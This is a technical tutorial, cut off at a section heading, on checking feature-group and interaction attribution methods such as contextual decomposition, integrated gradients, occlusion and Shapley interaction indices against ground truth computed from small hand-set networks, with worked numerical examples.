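# Testing group and interaction attributions against known ground truth

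## What a group or interaction score claims, and what counts as the truth

A neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers into an output. It might turn the brightness of each pixel in a photograph into a guess at what it shows, or a sentence from a film review, coded as numbers, into a score for how favourable the review is. Each piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word, is a feature. An attribution is a number that represents how much a feature, or a group of features, contributed to a particular output. Most attribution methods score features one at a time.

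In "not very good", the word "not" modifies the other two. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, point out that scoring words one at a time combines such joint effects with the words' separate effects. A high score for a word therefore doesn't show whether it mattered by itself or through its interaction with the words around it.

Several methods score groups of features. Contextual decomposition (CD) follows a chosen group through the network, layer by layer, and agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) uses the CD scores to merge words into phrases or pixels into patches. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, compare both with integrated gradients (IG), which adds up a feature's gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one, and with occlusion,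 which blanks features out. A trained network comes with no ground truth for these scores, so checking whether they are right requires constructing one. To do that, we must first define what the scores are supposed to measure.

### One formula, several answers

A feature's contribution depends on what the output would have been without it, but an ordinary network cannot run with part of its input missing. Attribution methods therefore replace the absent features with values from a reference input, called a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: all zeros, the average over the data, a random training example, or something suited to the kind of input, such as a blurred image.

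Take a network so simple that it computes f = 2a + b + 3ab, and explain its output at a = 1, b = 1, where f is 6. With zero as the baseline for both features, four runs give everything needed. The output is 0 with neither feature present, 2 with only a, 1 with only b, and 6 with both. So the separate effects are 2 and 1. They add up to 3, yet the output rose by 6. The missing 3 is the interaction effect, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to:

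f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither) = 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3

A group score is one attribution for the whole set. Here it is 6, which includes the separate effects as well as the interaction. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish this "joint" effect from the "interaction" effect. The two are easy to confuse, but a group score can be large even when there is no interaction.

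If the baseline moves to −1 for both features, the output at the baseline is −2 − 1 + 3 = 0. The output is −2 with a at 1 and b at −1, and −4 with the values swapped. The separate effects are therefore −2 and −4, the interaction effect is 6 + 2 + 4 + 0 = 12, and the group score is still 6. The network is the same, but feature a now lowers the output instead of raising it, and the interaction effect has quadrupled. Two more baselines suggest that this is not just a quirk of negative numbers.

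| Baseline (a, b) | Effect of a | Effect of b | Interaction effect | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −4 | 12 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | −2 | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The table follows from the general formulas that Fumagalli and colleagues give for functions of this shape. With baseline values a₀ and b₀, the interaction effect is 3(a − a₀)(b − b₀). It grows as both features move away from their baselines, changes sign when one of them is below its baseline, and is zero when either feature equals its baseline. The separate effect of a is 2(a − a₀) + 3b₀(a − a₀), so it includes part of the product term whenever b₀ is not zero. The group score stayed at 6 in the first two rows only because the output is 0 at both baselines.

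The coefficient 3 in the formula is therefore an interaction effect between a and b that is specific to this input and to a baseline of zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same observation about integrated gradients. It reports attributions for one network under two baselines and concludes that neither set is wrong, since a new baseline "changes the question being answered".

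If a function only adds up the separate effects of a and b, their interaction effect is zero from every baseline. Oh (2026) notes this for additive functions in general in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*. A tester can therefore say that two features do not interact without naming a baseline, but must name one to say how strongly, or even in which direction, two features do interact. A method that measured from −1 and returned 12 would be right, but a tester whose answer key held a 3 would mark it wrong.

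The choice of baseline can also bias a test toward certain attribution methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines tests that replace the top-ranked features with a baseline value and observe the output. It proves that, for a linear model, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the optimal methods on one such test when the replacement value is zero, but other methods are optimal when the replacement is random noise. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) concede that some models may have no input that represents the absence of features, and that baseline methods may then be unsuitable.

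Even a correct interaction effect gives little information about the logic behind it. Oh gives an example with two inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where "absent" means averaging over a feature's possible values. One function outputs 1 if either input exceeds 0.5, and the effect is measured at a point where both do. Another outputs 1 only if both inputs exceed 0.5, and the effect is measured where just one does. The interaction effect is −0.25 in both cases, even though each feature makes the other superfluous in the first, while the low feature keeps the output at 0 despite the high one in the second.

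### Three features and more

Let the network gain a third feature, also equal to 1, and compute g = 2a + b + 3ab + 4abc. With baseline zero the output is 10. The interaction effect of all three features follows by inclusion and exclusion: start from the output with all three present, subtract the outputs with two present, add back those with one, and subtract the output with none. That gives 10 − (6 + 2 + 1) + (2 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 4, which is the abc term and nothing else. For a group S of any size the rule is

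interaction(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T only),

where |S| and |T| count the features in each set. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and game theorists call a single term a Harsanyi dividend. In plain words, according to *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), it is the extra benefit from the features in S working together, beyond what they achieve alone or in smaller patterns. The terms for all groups add up to the whole change from the baseline, here 2 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 10.

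Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, among methods that score every possible group, only the Möbius term meets four modest conditions. The scores must sum to the change in output. A group must get zero if it contains a feature that has no influence, or if its features have no effect when all other features are at the baseline. Finally, a group's score must not change when the model is modified by adding a function in which that group has no interaction. This makes the Möbius term a good candidate for ground truth, provided everyone agrees on the baseline.

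According to *Learning to Understand* (2024), computing the full transform for n features takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, so a twenty-word sentence needs more than a million. Practical methods stop at pairs or score only some groups, and the scores are then no longer uniquely determined. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) shows that the conditions that single out one scheme for individual features no longer do so once an explanation includes interactions up to some maximum size.

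When only pairs may have scores, one scheme, the Shapley–Taylor index, splits the 4abc term evenly, giving 4/3 each to ab, ac and bc. The pair ac then has a positive score although the formula contains no ac term. The tester has to decide beforehand whether to count that as a false alarm.

With a third feature c, the score of the group a and b also depends on how it is measured. Keeping only a and b raises the output from 0 to 6, so the build-up score is 6. Removing them from the full input lowers the output from 10 to 0, so the occlusion score is 10. The interaction effect of a and b is 3 when c is absent and 7 when c is present. All four numbers are correct. Jumelet and Zuidema test both a method that removes a pair and one that keeps only the pair, and note that the two measure inversely.

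The surplus is a method's score for a group minus its scores for the members. With build-up scores, it equals the interaction effect for two features, but for a, b and c it is 10 − 2 − 1 − 0 = 7, which combines the three-way term with the pair term. ACD ranks candidate merges by a similar difference between the CD score of the enlarged group and the scores of the parts merged into it, so even an ideal ACD score would not be a Möbius term for larger groups.

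CD, as Singh and colleagues define it, splits the network's output into a part β for the chosen group and a remainder γ, and requires that β + γ equal the output. Any β meets this requirement if γ makes up the difference. The definition also doesn't equate β with the network's output on some altered input. A tester therefore has to decide which of the quantities above to compare β with, and a method can match one well and another badly.

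### Faithful to the model, or convincing to people

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, and plausible if it agrees with what people expect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

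Suppose a sentiment network has never learned what "not" does, and rates "not very good" as favourable. A faithful explanation would show a strong positive score for "very good" and no interaction with "not". A reader would think this explanation was wrong, and would accept a false one in which "not" flips the phrase. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement and human-provided labels kept out of faithfulness tests altogether. People who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations would not need them, and agreement with human-labelled phrases measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

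They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it because they would learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error, even though none of the highlights would correctly describe what the model did.

### The data and the fitted model

A network learns from data produced by some process in the world or, in a simulation, by a formula that the tester wrote. An explanation can be true of the network without being true of that process, and vice versa. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, identify two places where errors enter. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. Faithfulness concerns only descriptive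 accuracy.

When a model fits the data poorly, a correct explanation of it can be scored as wrong. Suppose a tester generates data from the polynomial 2a + b + 3ab, with a and b each 0 or 1 and all four combinations equally common, and fits a model that can only add. The best least-squares fit is −0.75 + 3.5a + 2.5b, so a correct explanation of this model reports effects of 3.5 and 2.5 and an interaction of zero. Scored against the original formula, all three numbers are wrong, while a method that ignored the model and printed 2, 1 and 3 would get a perfect score. Oh, who ran one benchmark on both the true functions and models fitted to them, warns that a fitted model can also create spurious interactions.

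A good fit helps, but models that fit the data perfectly can still have different interaction effects. Suppose a and b always have the same value in the data, both 0 or both 1. Then 6a, 3a + 3b and 6ab all reproduce every output. Measured from a baseline of zero, the interaction effect is 0 in the first two models and 6 in the third. More test data of the same kind can't distinguish them, because their outputs differ only at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The interaction effect depends on the outputs at those two inputs, which never appear in the training data.

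*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the Shapley value on real and simulated data. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could join the input. The "interventional" version fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, while the "observational" version fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. On a linear model that predicted deaths within five years without using body mass index, the interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, while the observational version gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model did use.

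Chen and colleagues then simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. They conclude that a biologist may well prefer the observational version, while a bank's rejected applicant, who needs to know what affected this particular model's output, should get the interventional one. That seems right as advice on use, but the result is a warning for anyone testing faithfulness, because ground truth taken from the data favoured the version that can credit features the model never uses.

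Singh and colleagues call simulation studies a "weaker form of reality check". They say such a study needs a simulation that captures reality well, a model powerful enough to recover the process that generated the data, and enough training data for near-perfect accuracy on new cases.

### Two questions for every test

A tester who sets a network's weights by hand can compute every interaction effect directly. Jumelet and Zuidema call such a network a glass box. In what they call a grey box, the tester shapes the training data so that the network must rely on particular cues, but can't fully see its inner workings. The tester must then infer the ground truth from the network's behaviour, and the example of a and b moving together shows how that inference can fail.

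A wrong explanation can still pass some tests. On the polynomial, a method that gave all 6 points to a and none to b would pass a check that scores sum to the change in output. A method that copied the training formula would pass any test that used the formula as its answer key, even if the model had learned something else. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that one counterexample can disprove faithfulness, while proving it might require checking the entire input space. They add that every explanation method will fail somewhere because it is an approximation. They would prefer that testers measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

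## How the methods under test compute their scores

A tester needs to know what a method computes before comparing its score with a known answer. A single neuron is enough to show how far the methods differ. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, a common activation function, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

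Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the neuron acts as a logical AND. With a baseline of zero, each feature's separate effect at a = b = 1 is 0, and the interaction effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

In the formulas below, f(S) is the output when the features in S keep their real values and all others take their baseline values. N is the full input, and ∅ is the baseline with no features present.

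### Occlusion, build-up and integrated gradients

Two of the scores need nothing but extra runs of the network:

build-up(S) = f(S) − f(∅)

occlusion(S) = f(N) − f(N without S)

On the AND neuron, build-up assigns a score of 0 to both a and b, because neither raises the output alone, and a score of 1 to the pair. Occlusion assigns a score of 1 to a, to b and to the pair, because removing any of them lowers the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion therefore counts the same unit of output once for a and again for b.

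For two features, occlusion's surplus is always the interaction effect with its sign reversed:

[f(a, b) − f(∅)] − [f(a, b) − f(b)] − [f(a, b) − f(a)] = −[f(a, b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(∅)]

Occlusion keeps any other input features present in all four runs, whereas build-up keeps them absent. For the earlier polynomial 2a + b + 3ab + 4abc, the surplus of a and b is therefore −7 with occlusion and 3 with build-up. A tester who forgets that occlusion flips the sign would conclude that it gets the sign of every interaction wrong.

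IG uses the slope of the output instead of removing features. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, write the score of feature i as

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + t(x − x′), for t from 0 to 1,

where x is the input and x′ the baseline. On the AND neuron the path moves a and b together from 0 to 1, so the output along it is ReLU(2t − 1). The output is flat until t = 0.5. After that, its slope with respect to each feature is 1, so a and b get 0.5 each. The scores add up to the whole change in output, as they do for any differentiable function, and Janizek and colleagues call this property completeness.

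IG doesn't define a separate score for groups. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) computes IG scores for phrases by adding up the scores of their words. The surplus is then that sum minus itself, which is 0 for every group in every network. IG splits an interaction among the features that take part in it, so adding up their scores can't show whether they interacted.

The baseline must be chosen carefully here too. Murdoch and colleagues report that getting reasonable IG values took extended experimentation and correspondence with the method's creators. They settled on a baseline of full stops and divided the scores in each review by their standard deviation. This rescaling keeps the ranking within a review, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

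### Contextual decomposition

CD runs the network once on the full input and splits every neuron's activation into the group's part β and the remainder γ. At the input, β holds the group's values and γ holds the values of all other inputs. Each layer has a rule that turns the incoming β and γ into new ones that add up to the layer's real output. The group's score is the β at the network's output.

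Murdoch and colleagues designed the original rules for the LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory along. At each word it computes

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content,

where the gates are numbers between 0 and 1. The gates and the new content are themselves activations of a sum, to which the current word, the earlier state and a bias all contribute. CD splits each activation into these contributions and multiplies out the products. Products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go to β. Products that involve any other word go to γ, as does a bias multiplied by a bias.

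If a network simply multiplied a by b, with no biases or activation functions, this rule would give each feature 0 and the pair ab. The surplus would be exactly the interaction effect. But the gates of an LSTM contain activation functions, and CD treats these differently. The contributions to an activation have no natural order, so Murdoch and colleagues average over all the orders in which they could be added. They saw better results when the bias always came first. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, write the resulting rule compactly, with σ for the activation function and ζ for the bias:

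β_new = ½[σ(β + γ + ζ) − σ(γ + ζ)] + ½[σ(β + ζ) − σ(ζ)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding the group's part when the rest is present, and the second is its effect when the rest is absent. For a single neuron with a baseline of zero, these are the occlusion and build-up scores, so CD returns their average. If the neuron's only inputs are a pair of features, the pair's surpluses under the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. They cancel in the average, so CD's surplus is 0 however strongly the two features interact.

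Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, extended CD to other architectures, including the convolutional networks used for images. Their rule for a linear layer, with W for the weights, also divides the bias:

β_new = Wβ + bias · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ_new = Wγ + bias · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

The larger contribution gets the larger share of the bias, whatever its sign. The formula has no value when Wβ and Wγ are both 0, so an implementation needs a convention for that case. For ReLU, the group's part passes through alone and γ takes what is left:

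β_new = ReLU(β)

γ_new = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in a small region of the image. CD finds the position with the largest activation in the real run and passes on the β and γ from that position. Suppose one position has β = 3 and γ = −2, and another has β = 0 and γ = 2. The totals are 1 and 2, so CD picks the second position and the new β is 0. If the rest of the image had been blank, the layer would have kept the first position and the group's score would have been 3.

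Singh and colleagues first applied the LSTM activation rule to image networks, but it did not perform well on deep ones. They report that the new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming unrealistically large in areas that should not influence the decision, and that splitting the bias made the heat maps less noisy. The changes had little effect on their smaller models for film reviews and handwritten digits. These judgements were based on how the maps looked, so they are evidence of plausibility but do not show which set of rules is more faithful.

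The AND neuron has weights of 1 and 1, a bias of −1, and a ReLU. Each cell in the table gives the group's part first and the remainder second.

| Step | Group a | Group b | Group a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted inputs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Shares of the bias | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| After the linear layer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| After ReLU | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

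CD therefore gives 0.5 to a, 0.5 to b and 1 to the pair. The LSTM rule gives the same scores. For a alone, β = 1, γ = 1 and ζ = −1, so the score is ½[ReLU(1) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(0) − ReLU(−1)] = 0.5, and b gets the same score by symmetry. For the pair, β = 2 and γ = 0, so both brackets equal ReLU(1) − ReLU(−1) = 1 and the score is 1.

| Method | a | b | a and b | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
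| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| IG, summed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| CD, either rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

At this input, CD gives the same scores (0.5, 0.5 and 1) for an AND as for a network that computes the average (a + b)/2, even though the features in the average do not interact.

The two versions of CD don't always agree. For ReLU(2a − b) at a = b = 1, the output is 1 and the interaction effect is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1. The LSTM rule gives scores of 1.5 for a, −0.5 for b and 1 for the pair, so the surplus is 0, as before. The newer rules give 2, 0 and 1, so the surplus is −1, which is correct. When a network has only linear and ReLU layers and no biases, following β through the newer rules is the same as running the network with everything outside the group set to zero, which makes CD identical to build-up.

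CD misses the interaction in the AND neuron because of how it splits the bias. When two inputs push a ReLU neuron in the same direction, CD gives each a share of the bias proportional to its push, and therefore the same proportion of the output. The shares add up to the full output, so the surplus is 0 whatever the bias. Because CD scores depend on the weights and biases inside the network, two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

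CD also divides up the full output instead of its change from a baseline. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) illustrates this with ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1, where CD divides the final 1 between the groups. With all three features at 1, CD gives 3.75 to the group x₁ and x₃ and 1.25 to x₂, which add up to the full output of 5. Build-up gives them 2 and 1, which add up to 3, the change from the output of 2 when every feature is zero. These CD scores would count as wrong under an answer key based on changes from zero, even though x₂ doesn't interact with the other two features.

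### How ACD merges features

A sentence contains many possible phrases, and an image contains far more possible patches. ACD searches for a small number of groups to display. It works as follows:

1. Compute the CD score of every single feature and put the features in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take out all groups whose priority is within a set percentage of the highest, and add them to the hierarchy.
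3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word or pixel to form candidate groups.
4. Put the candidates in the queue with a priority equal to the CD score of the candidate minus the CD score of the group it extends.
5. Repeat from step 2. For text, stop when all words have been selected. For images, stop after a set number of rounds and merge the remaining groups one by one.

Singh and colleagues set the percentage to 90 for text and 95 for images. For large photographs, they start from blocks of pixels to save computation. One CD calculation takes about as much computation as one run of the network. The procedure would also work with any other method that can score groups.

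The 2021 chapter by Singh and colleagues calls the difference in step 4 the "CD interaction score", but it isn't an interaction effect. It leaves out the score of the feature being added, so

join score = surplus + score of the added feature.

In a network that computes a + 5b, extending a by b at a = b = 1 has a join score of 6 − 1 = 5, even though the features do not interact. The same step in the AND neuron, whose output depends entirely on the interaction, has a join score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The join score can also depend on which feature comes first, since extending b by a in the additive network gives 6 − 5 = 1.

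A merge in an ACD hierarchy is therefore weak evidence that its parts interact, because a neighbour with a high score of its own can be added to a group without interacting with anything. To test for interactions, one has to compute the surplus from the CD scores at the nodes, and on the AND neuron that surplus is 0.

### Scores that depend on context

Jin and colleagues object that CD and ACD scores for a phrase depend on the words around it. They argue that measuring what combining two phrases adds requires scoring each phrase independently of its context. If the score of "good" already includes part of its interaction with "not", subtracting it from the score of "not good" removes some of the interaction they want to measure.

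In CD, the rest of the sentence affects β because γ appears in the LSTM activation rule. In the newer rules that ACD uses, γ affects β through the way the bias is split. In the LSTM version, other words also affect β through the output gate, which Murdoch and colleagues leave undivided and which depends on every word read so far. In image networks, the rest of the input also helps determine which position max-pooling selects.

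The objection holds for the AND neuron. When b is 1, CD scores a at 0.5. When b is 0, the whole bias goes to a, so β = 1 − 1 = 0 and the score is 0. The LSTM rule also gives 0. The effect of a alone is the same in both cases, so the 0.5 is half of the interaction. CD credits the other half to b, so subtracting the two scores from the pair's score leaves 0.

An occlusion score depends on context by design, because it measures what a phrase does in a particular sentence. This dependence is not a fault in itself. The objection applies to treating the surplus as an interaction effect. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their own requirement somewhat changes what the score measures, since a score that ignores the sentence describes the model's average behaviour.

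They propose two methods that average over other contexts. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) replaces the words near the phrase with alternatives drawn from a language model, a network trained to predict likely words. For each sampled context it measures how much the output falls when padding replaces the phrase, and it averages the results:

SOC(phrase) = average over contexts of [output with the phrase − output with the phrase padded out]

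In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues sample 20 sets of replacements for the ten words adjacent to the phrase. They leave words further away unchanged, so the score is independent only of the nearby context.

Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. It replaces CD's activation rule with

β_new = average over sampled contexts of [σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)],

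where γ now includes the bias and comes from the sampled sentences instead of the real one. SCD treats the products in an LSTM in the same way. A product of the phrase with a sampled context word therefore counts toward the phrase, whereas the original CD would put it in γ.

Sampling alone doesn't make the surplus equal to the interaction effect. Suppose the other feature of the AND neuron is 1 in a fraction q of the sampled contexts. SOC and SCD then both give a score of q to each of a and b, and a score of 1 to the pair, so the surplus is 1 − 2q. This is 1 when q is 0, as with build-up, −1 when q is 1, as with occlusion, and 0 when q is 1/2, as with CD. The scores no longer vary with the real value of b, but how much of the interaction they include depends on how often the language model sets the other feature to 1.

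Build-up fully meets the context independence requirement because it resets everything outside the group to a fixed baseline. Jin and colleagues compare against a similar method that feeds only the phrase to the network, which they call a naive but neglected baseline.

### Methods built to score interactions

The rivals of CD in later tests score the interaction itself. Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues propose, applies IG twice. The IG score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so a second application can measure how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features the result is

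IH(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫∫ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at the point x′ + st(x − x′),

with s and t each running from 0 to 1. The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other feature moves. What remains of a feature's IG score after subtracting all its interactions is its main effect. The main effects and the interactions, with each pair counted in both orders, add up to the change in output.

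Janizek and colleagues integrate along a path because the second derivative at the input can be misleading on its own. They trained a network on exclusive or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on. The network's output was flat around all four inputs, so the second derivatives there were 0. Their method, Integrated Hessians, detected the negative interaction between the two features when both were on.

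ReLU networks cause a further difficulty. They consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, and the second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. Applied directly, the formula would return 0 for the AND neuron and for every other ReLU network. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, note that the same problem affects interaction detectors based on mixed derivatives in general. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus,

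SoftPlus(z) = (1/k) · log(1 + e^(kz)),

a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as k grows. The network needs no retraining, and they cite a proof that its outputs and first-order attributions barely change. A smaller k also means that fewer steps are needed to approximate the integrals, but it moves the explained network further from the original.

Even with smoothing, the method does not return the interaction effect defined by switching features on and off, which is 1 in both of the following examples. For the AND neuron with a very sharp SoftPlus, the second derivative is a narrow spike along the line a + b = 1, and the double integral is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, for each order of the two features. The interaction score therefore totals 0.35, and each feature gets a main effect of 0.33, although neither does anything alone. For the product ab at a = b = 1, the interaction score is 0.25 in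 each order, and each main effect is also 0.25. The scores sum correctly, but a tester should use them to rank pairs rather than compare their sizes with the true interaction effect.

The Shapley interaction indices use the on-off definition directly. They start from the interaction effect of i and j when a set T of other features is already present:

Δ(T) = f(T, i, j) − f(T, i) − f(T, j) + f(T)

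Each index is a weighted average of Δ(T) over all possible sets T. For a pair among n features, the Shapley interaction index gives Δ(T) the weight t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!, where t is the number of other features in T. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines the Shapley–Taylor index, which uses the weight 2/n divided by the number of ways to choose t features from n − 1. When the explanation stops at pairs, this index gives each single feature its build-up score. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every T equally.

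The AND neuron has only two features, so all three indices return 1 for the pair. They do not all agree on 2a + b + 3ab + 4abc at a = b = c = 1, where the interaction effect of a and b is 3 without c and 7 with it. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices take the plain average of these two effects and return 5. The Shapley–Taylor index gives more weight to the effect without c and returns 4.33.

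The Shapley–Taylor scores for single features and pairs add up to 10, the change in output. The Shapley interaction indices for the pairs add up to 9, and adding the Shapley values of the single features brings the total to 19. Tsai and colleagues explain that the Shapley interaction index replaces this sum condition with the condition that the interaction of i and j equals i's Shapley value when j is always present minus its value when j is always absent. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that dropping the sum condition can amplify interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs.

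Like the full Möbius transform, these indices take exponentially many model runs to compute exactly, so testers usually have to sample. An error in a test can then come from the sampling rather than the index. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even with sampling, computing the Shapley interaction index for all pairs of 500 features on 1,000 inputs would take about 1,000 hours.

Archipelago (Tsang et al., 2020) separates finding interactions from scoring them. Its detector, ArchDetect, measures Δ for each pair in only two contexts, one with all other features at their real values and one with them at the baseline, and averages the squared results. The general formula also divides Δ by the distances of the two features from their baselines, but Tsang and colleagues set these distances to 1 for text and images. Archipelago then merges pairs that share a feature into larger groups, and ArchAttribute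 assigns each group its build-up score.

Tsang and colleagues separate the two steps because they think an interaction effect makes a poor attribution. In a review containing "bad" and "awful", both words are negative, but together they may lower the output by less than the sum of their separate effects, which makes the interaction effect positive. Tsang and colleagues argue that readers would expect a negative score for such a pair, as the build-up score gives. Their argument is about plausibility, but using the build-up score also means that ArchAttribute measures a different quantity from the Shapley indices. On the AND neuron, the build-up score and the interaction effect are equal, so both approaches give 1.

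Squaring removes the sign, so ArchDetect can show that two features interact but not in which direction. Using two contexts keeps the number of runs roughly proportional to the square of the number of features, but it misses some interactions. Suppose a network computes abc(1 − d), and all four features are 1 with a baseline of 0. The features a and b interact when c is present and d is absent, but ArchDetect tests them only with c and d both present or both absent. In both contexts the output is 0 whatever a and b are, so the pair gets a score of 0. Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions requiring a mixture of real and baseline values are unlikely in practice, but a tester can deliberately build one into a network.

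## Testing on a network with hand-set weights

A tester who sets a network's weights by hand proceeds as follows:

1. Choose weights and biases that make the network compute a known formula.
2. Run the network with every combination of features present and absent, and calculate the separate effects and interaction effects from the outputs.
3. Run the method on the same network with the same baseline.
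4. Compare the method's scores with the calculated effects.

The small examples below all use two features, a and b, with input a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero. "CD" means the newer rules that ACD uses, unless the text names the LSTM rule.

### Suppression and exclusive-or

In the network ReLU(a − b), feature b suppresses feature a. The output is 1 when only a is present and 0 in the other three cases. The separate effects of a and b are therefore 1 and 0, and the interaction effect is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1.

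CD gets all three right. Its part for a is 1 before and after the ReLU. Its part for b is −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it. Its part for the pair is 0 before and after, so the surplus is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1.

IG gives 0 to both features, because the output stays at 0 along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This path runs along the kink of the ReLU, where the slope has no single value, so the two zeros rely on the usual software convention that the slope there is 0. IG also gives 0 to both features for ReLU(a − 2b), which has the same true effects, and that result doesn't depend on the convention because the path leaves the kink immediately.

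One way to build exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one feature is on, is

ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1),

where one neuron counts the active features and the other is the AND neuron from before. Each separate effect is 1, and the interaction effect is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. CD gives a 1 from the counting neuron and 0.5 from the AND neuron, so its score is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Feature b gets 0 in the same way, and the pair gets 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. These are also the scores CD would give to a network that ignored both features. IG fails too, because the slope for each feature is 1 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second half.

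Every method gives the pair a score of 0 on both networks, so the table leaves that score out.

| Method | Suppression: a, b | Suppression: surplus | Exclusive-or: a, b | Exclusive-or: surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1, 0 | −1 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| Build-up | 1, 0 | −1 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| Occlusion | 0, −1 | 1 | −1, −1 | 2 |
| IG, summed | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| CD | 1, 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
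| CD, LSTM rule | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Build-up is right here by definition, because the tester calculates the true effects from the same runs, so the match doesn't count in its favor. Occlusion reverses the sign of the surplus, as it does for any two features. A tester who wanted to know what each feature does when the other is present would treat occlusion's scores as the truth and mark build-up's as wrong.

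IG also has trouble with suppression in larger networks. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of small test networks, most of them hand-set, that each isolate one kind of behaviour. One network pairs ten continuous features with ten "cancellation" features that can cancel their effects. IG's mean squared error against the answer key was 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation pushes the slopes in the hidden layer to zero, so IG gives no attribution to either the cancelled feature or the one cancelling it. The sampling method also tries inputs in which the cancelling feature is absent.

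Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, found a more extreme case. Hao set the weights of four LSTMs by hand, one of which reads a string of brackets and predicts the next closing bracket. The right answer depends on the last bracket that is still open, so Hao expected that bracket to get the largest score. This network multiplies its signals by a very large constant, which pushes its activation functions onto their flat parts. IG and two simpler gradient-based methods gave every bracket a score of zero, although the network solves the task perfectly.

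Testing against known answers can also reveal software bugs. Lee and colleagues tested DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from the baseline back through the network, on a model in which some features had no effect on the predicted class. The version in a popular library had an average error of 62.9 on those features. It applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to 0.

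### The same function, wired differently

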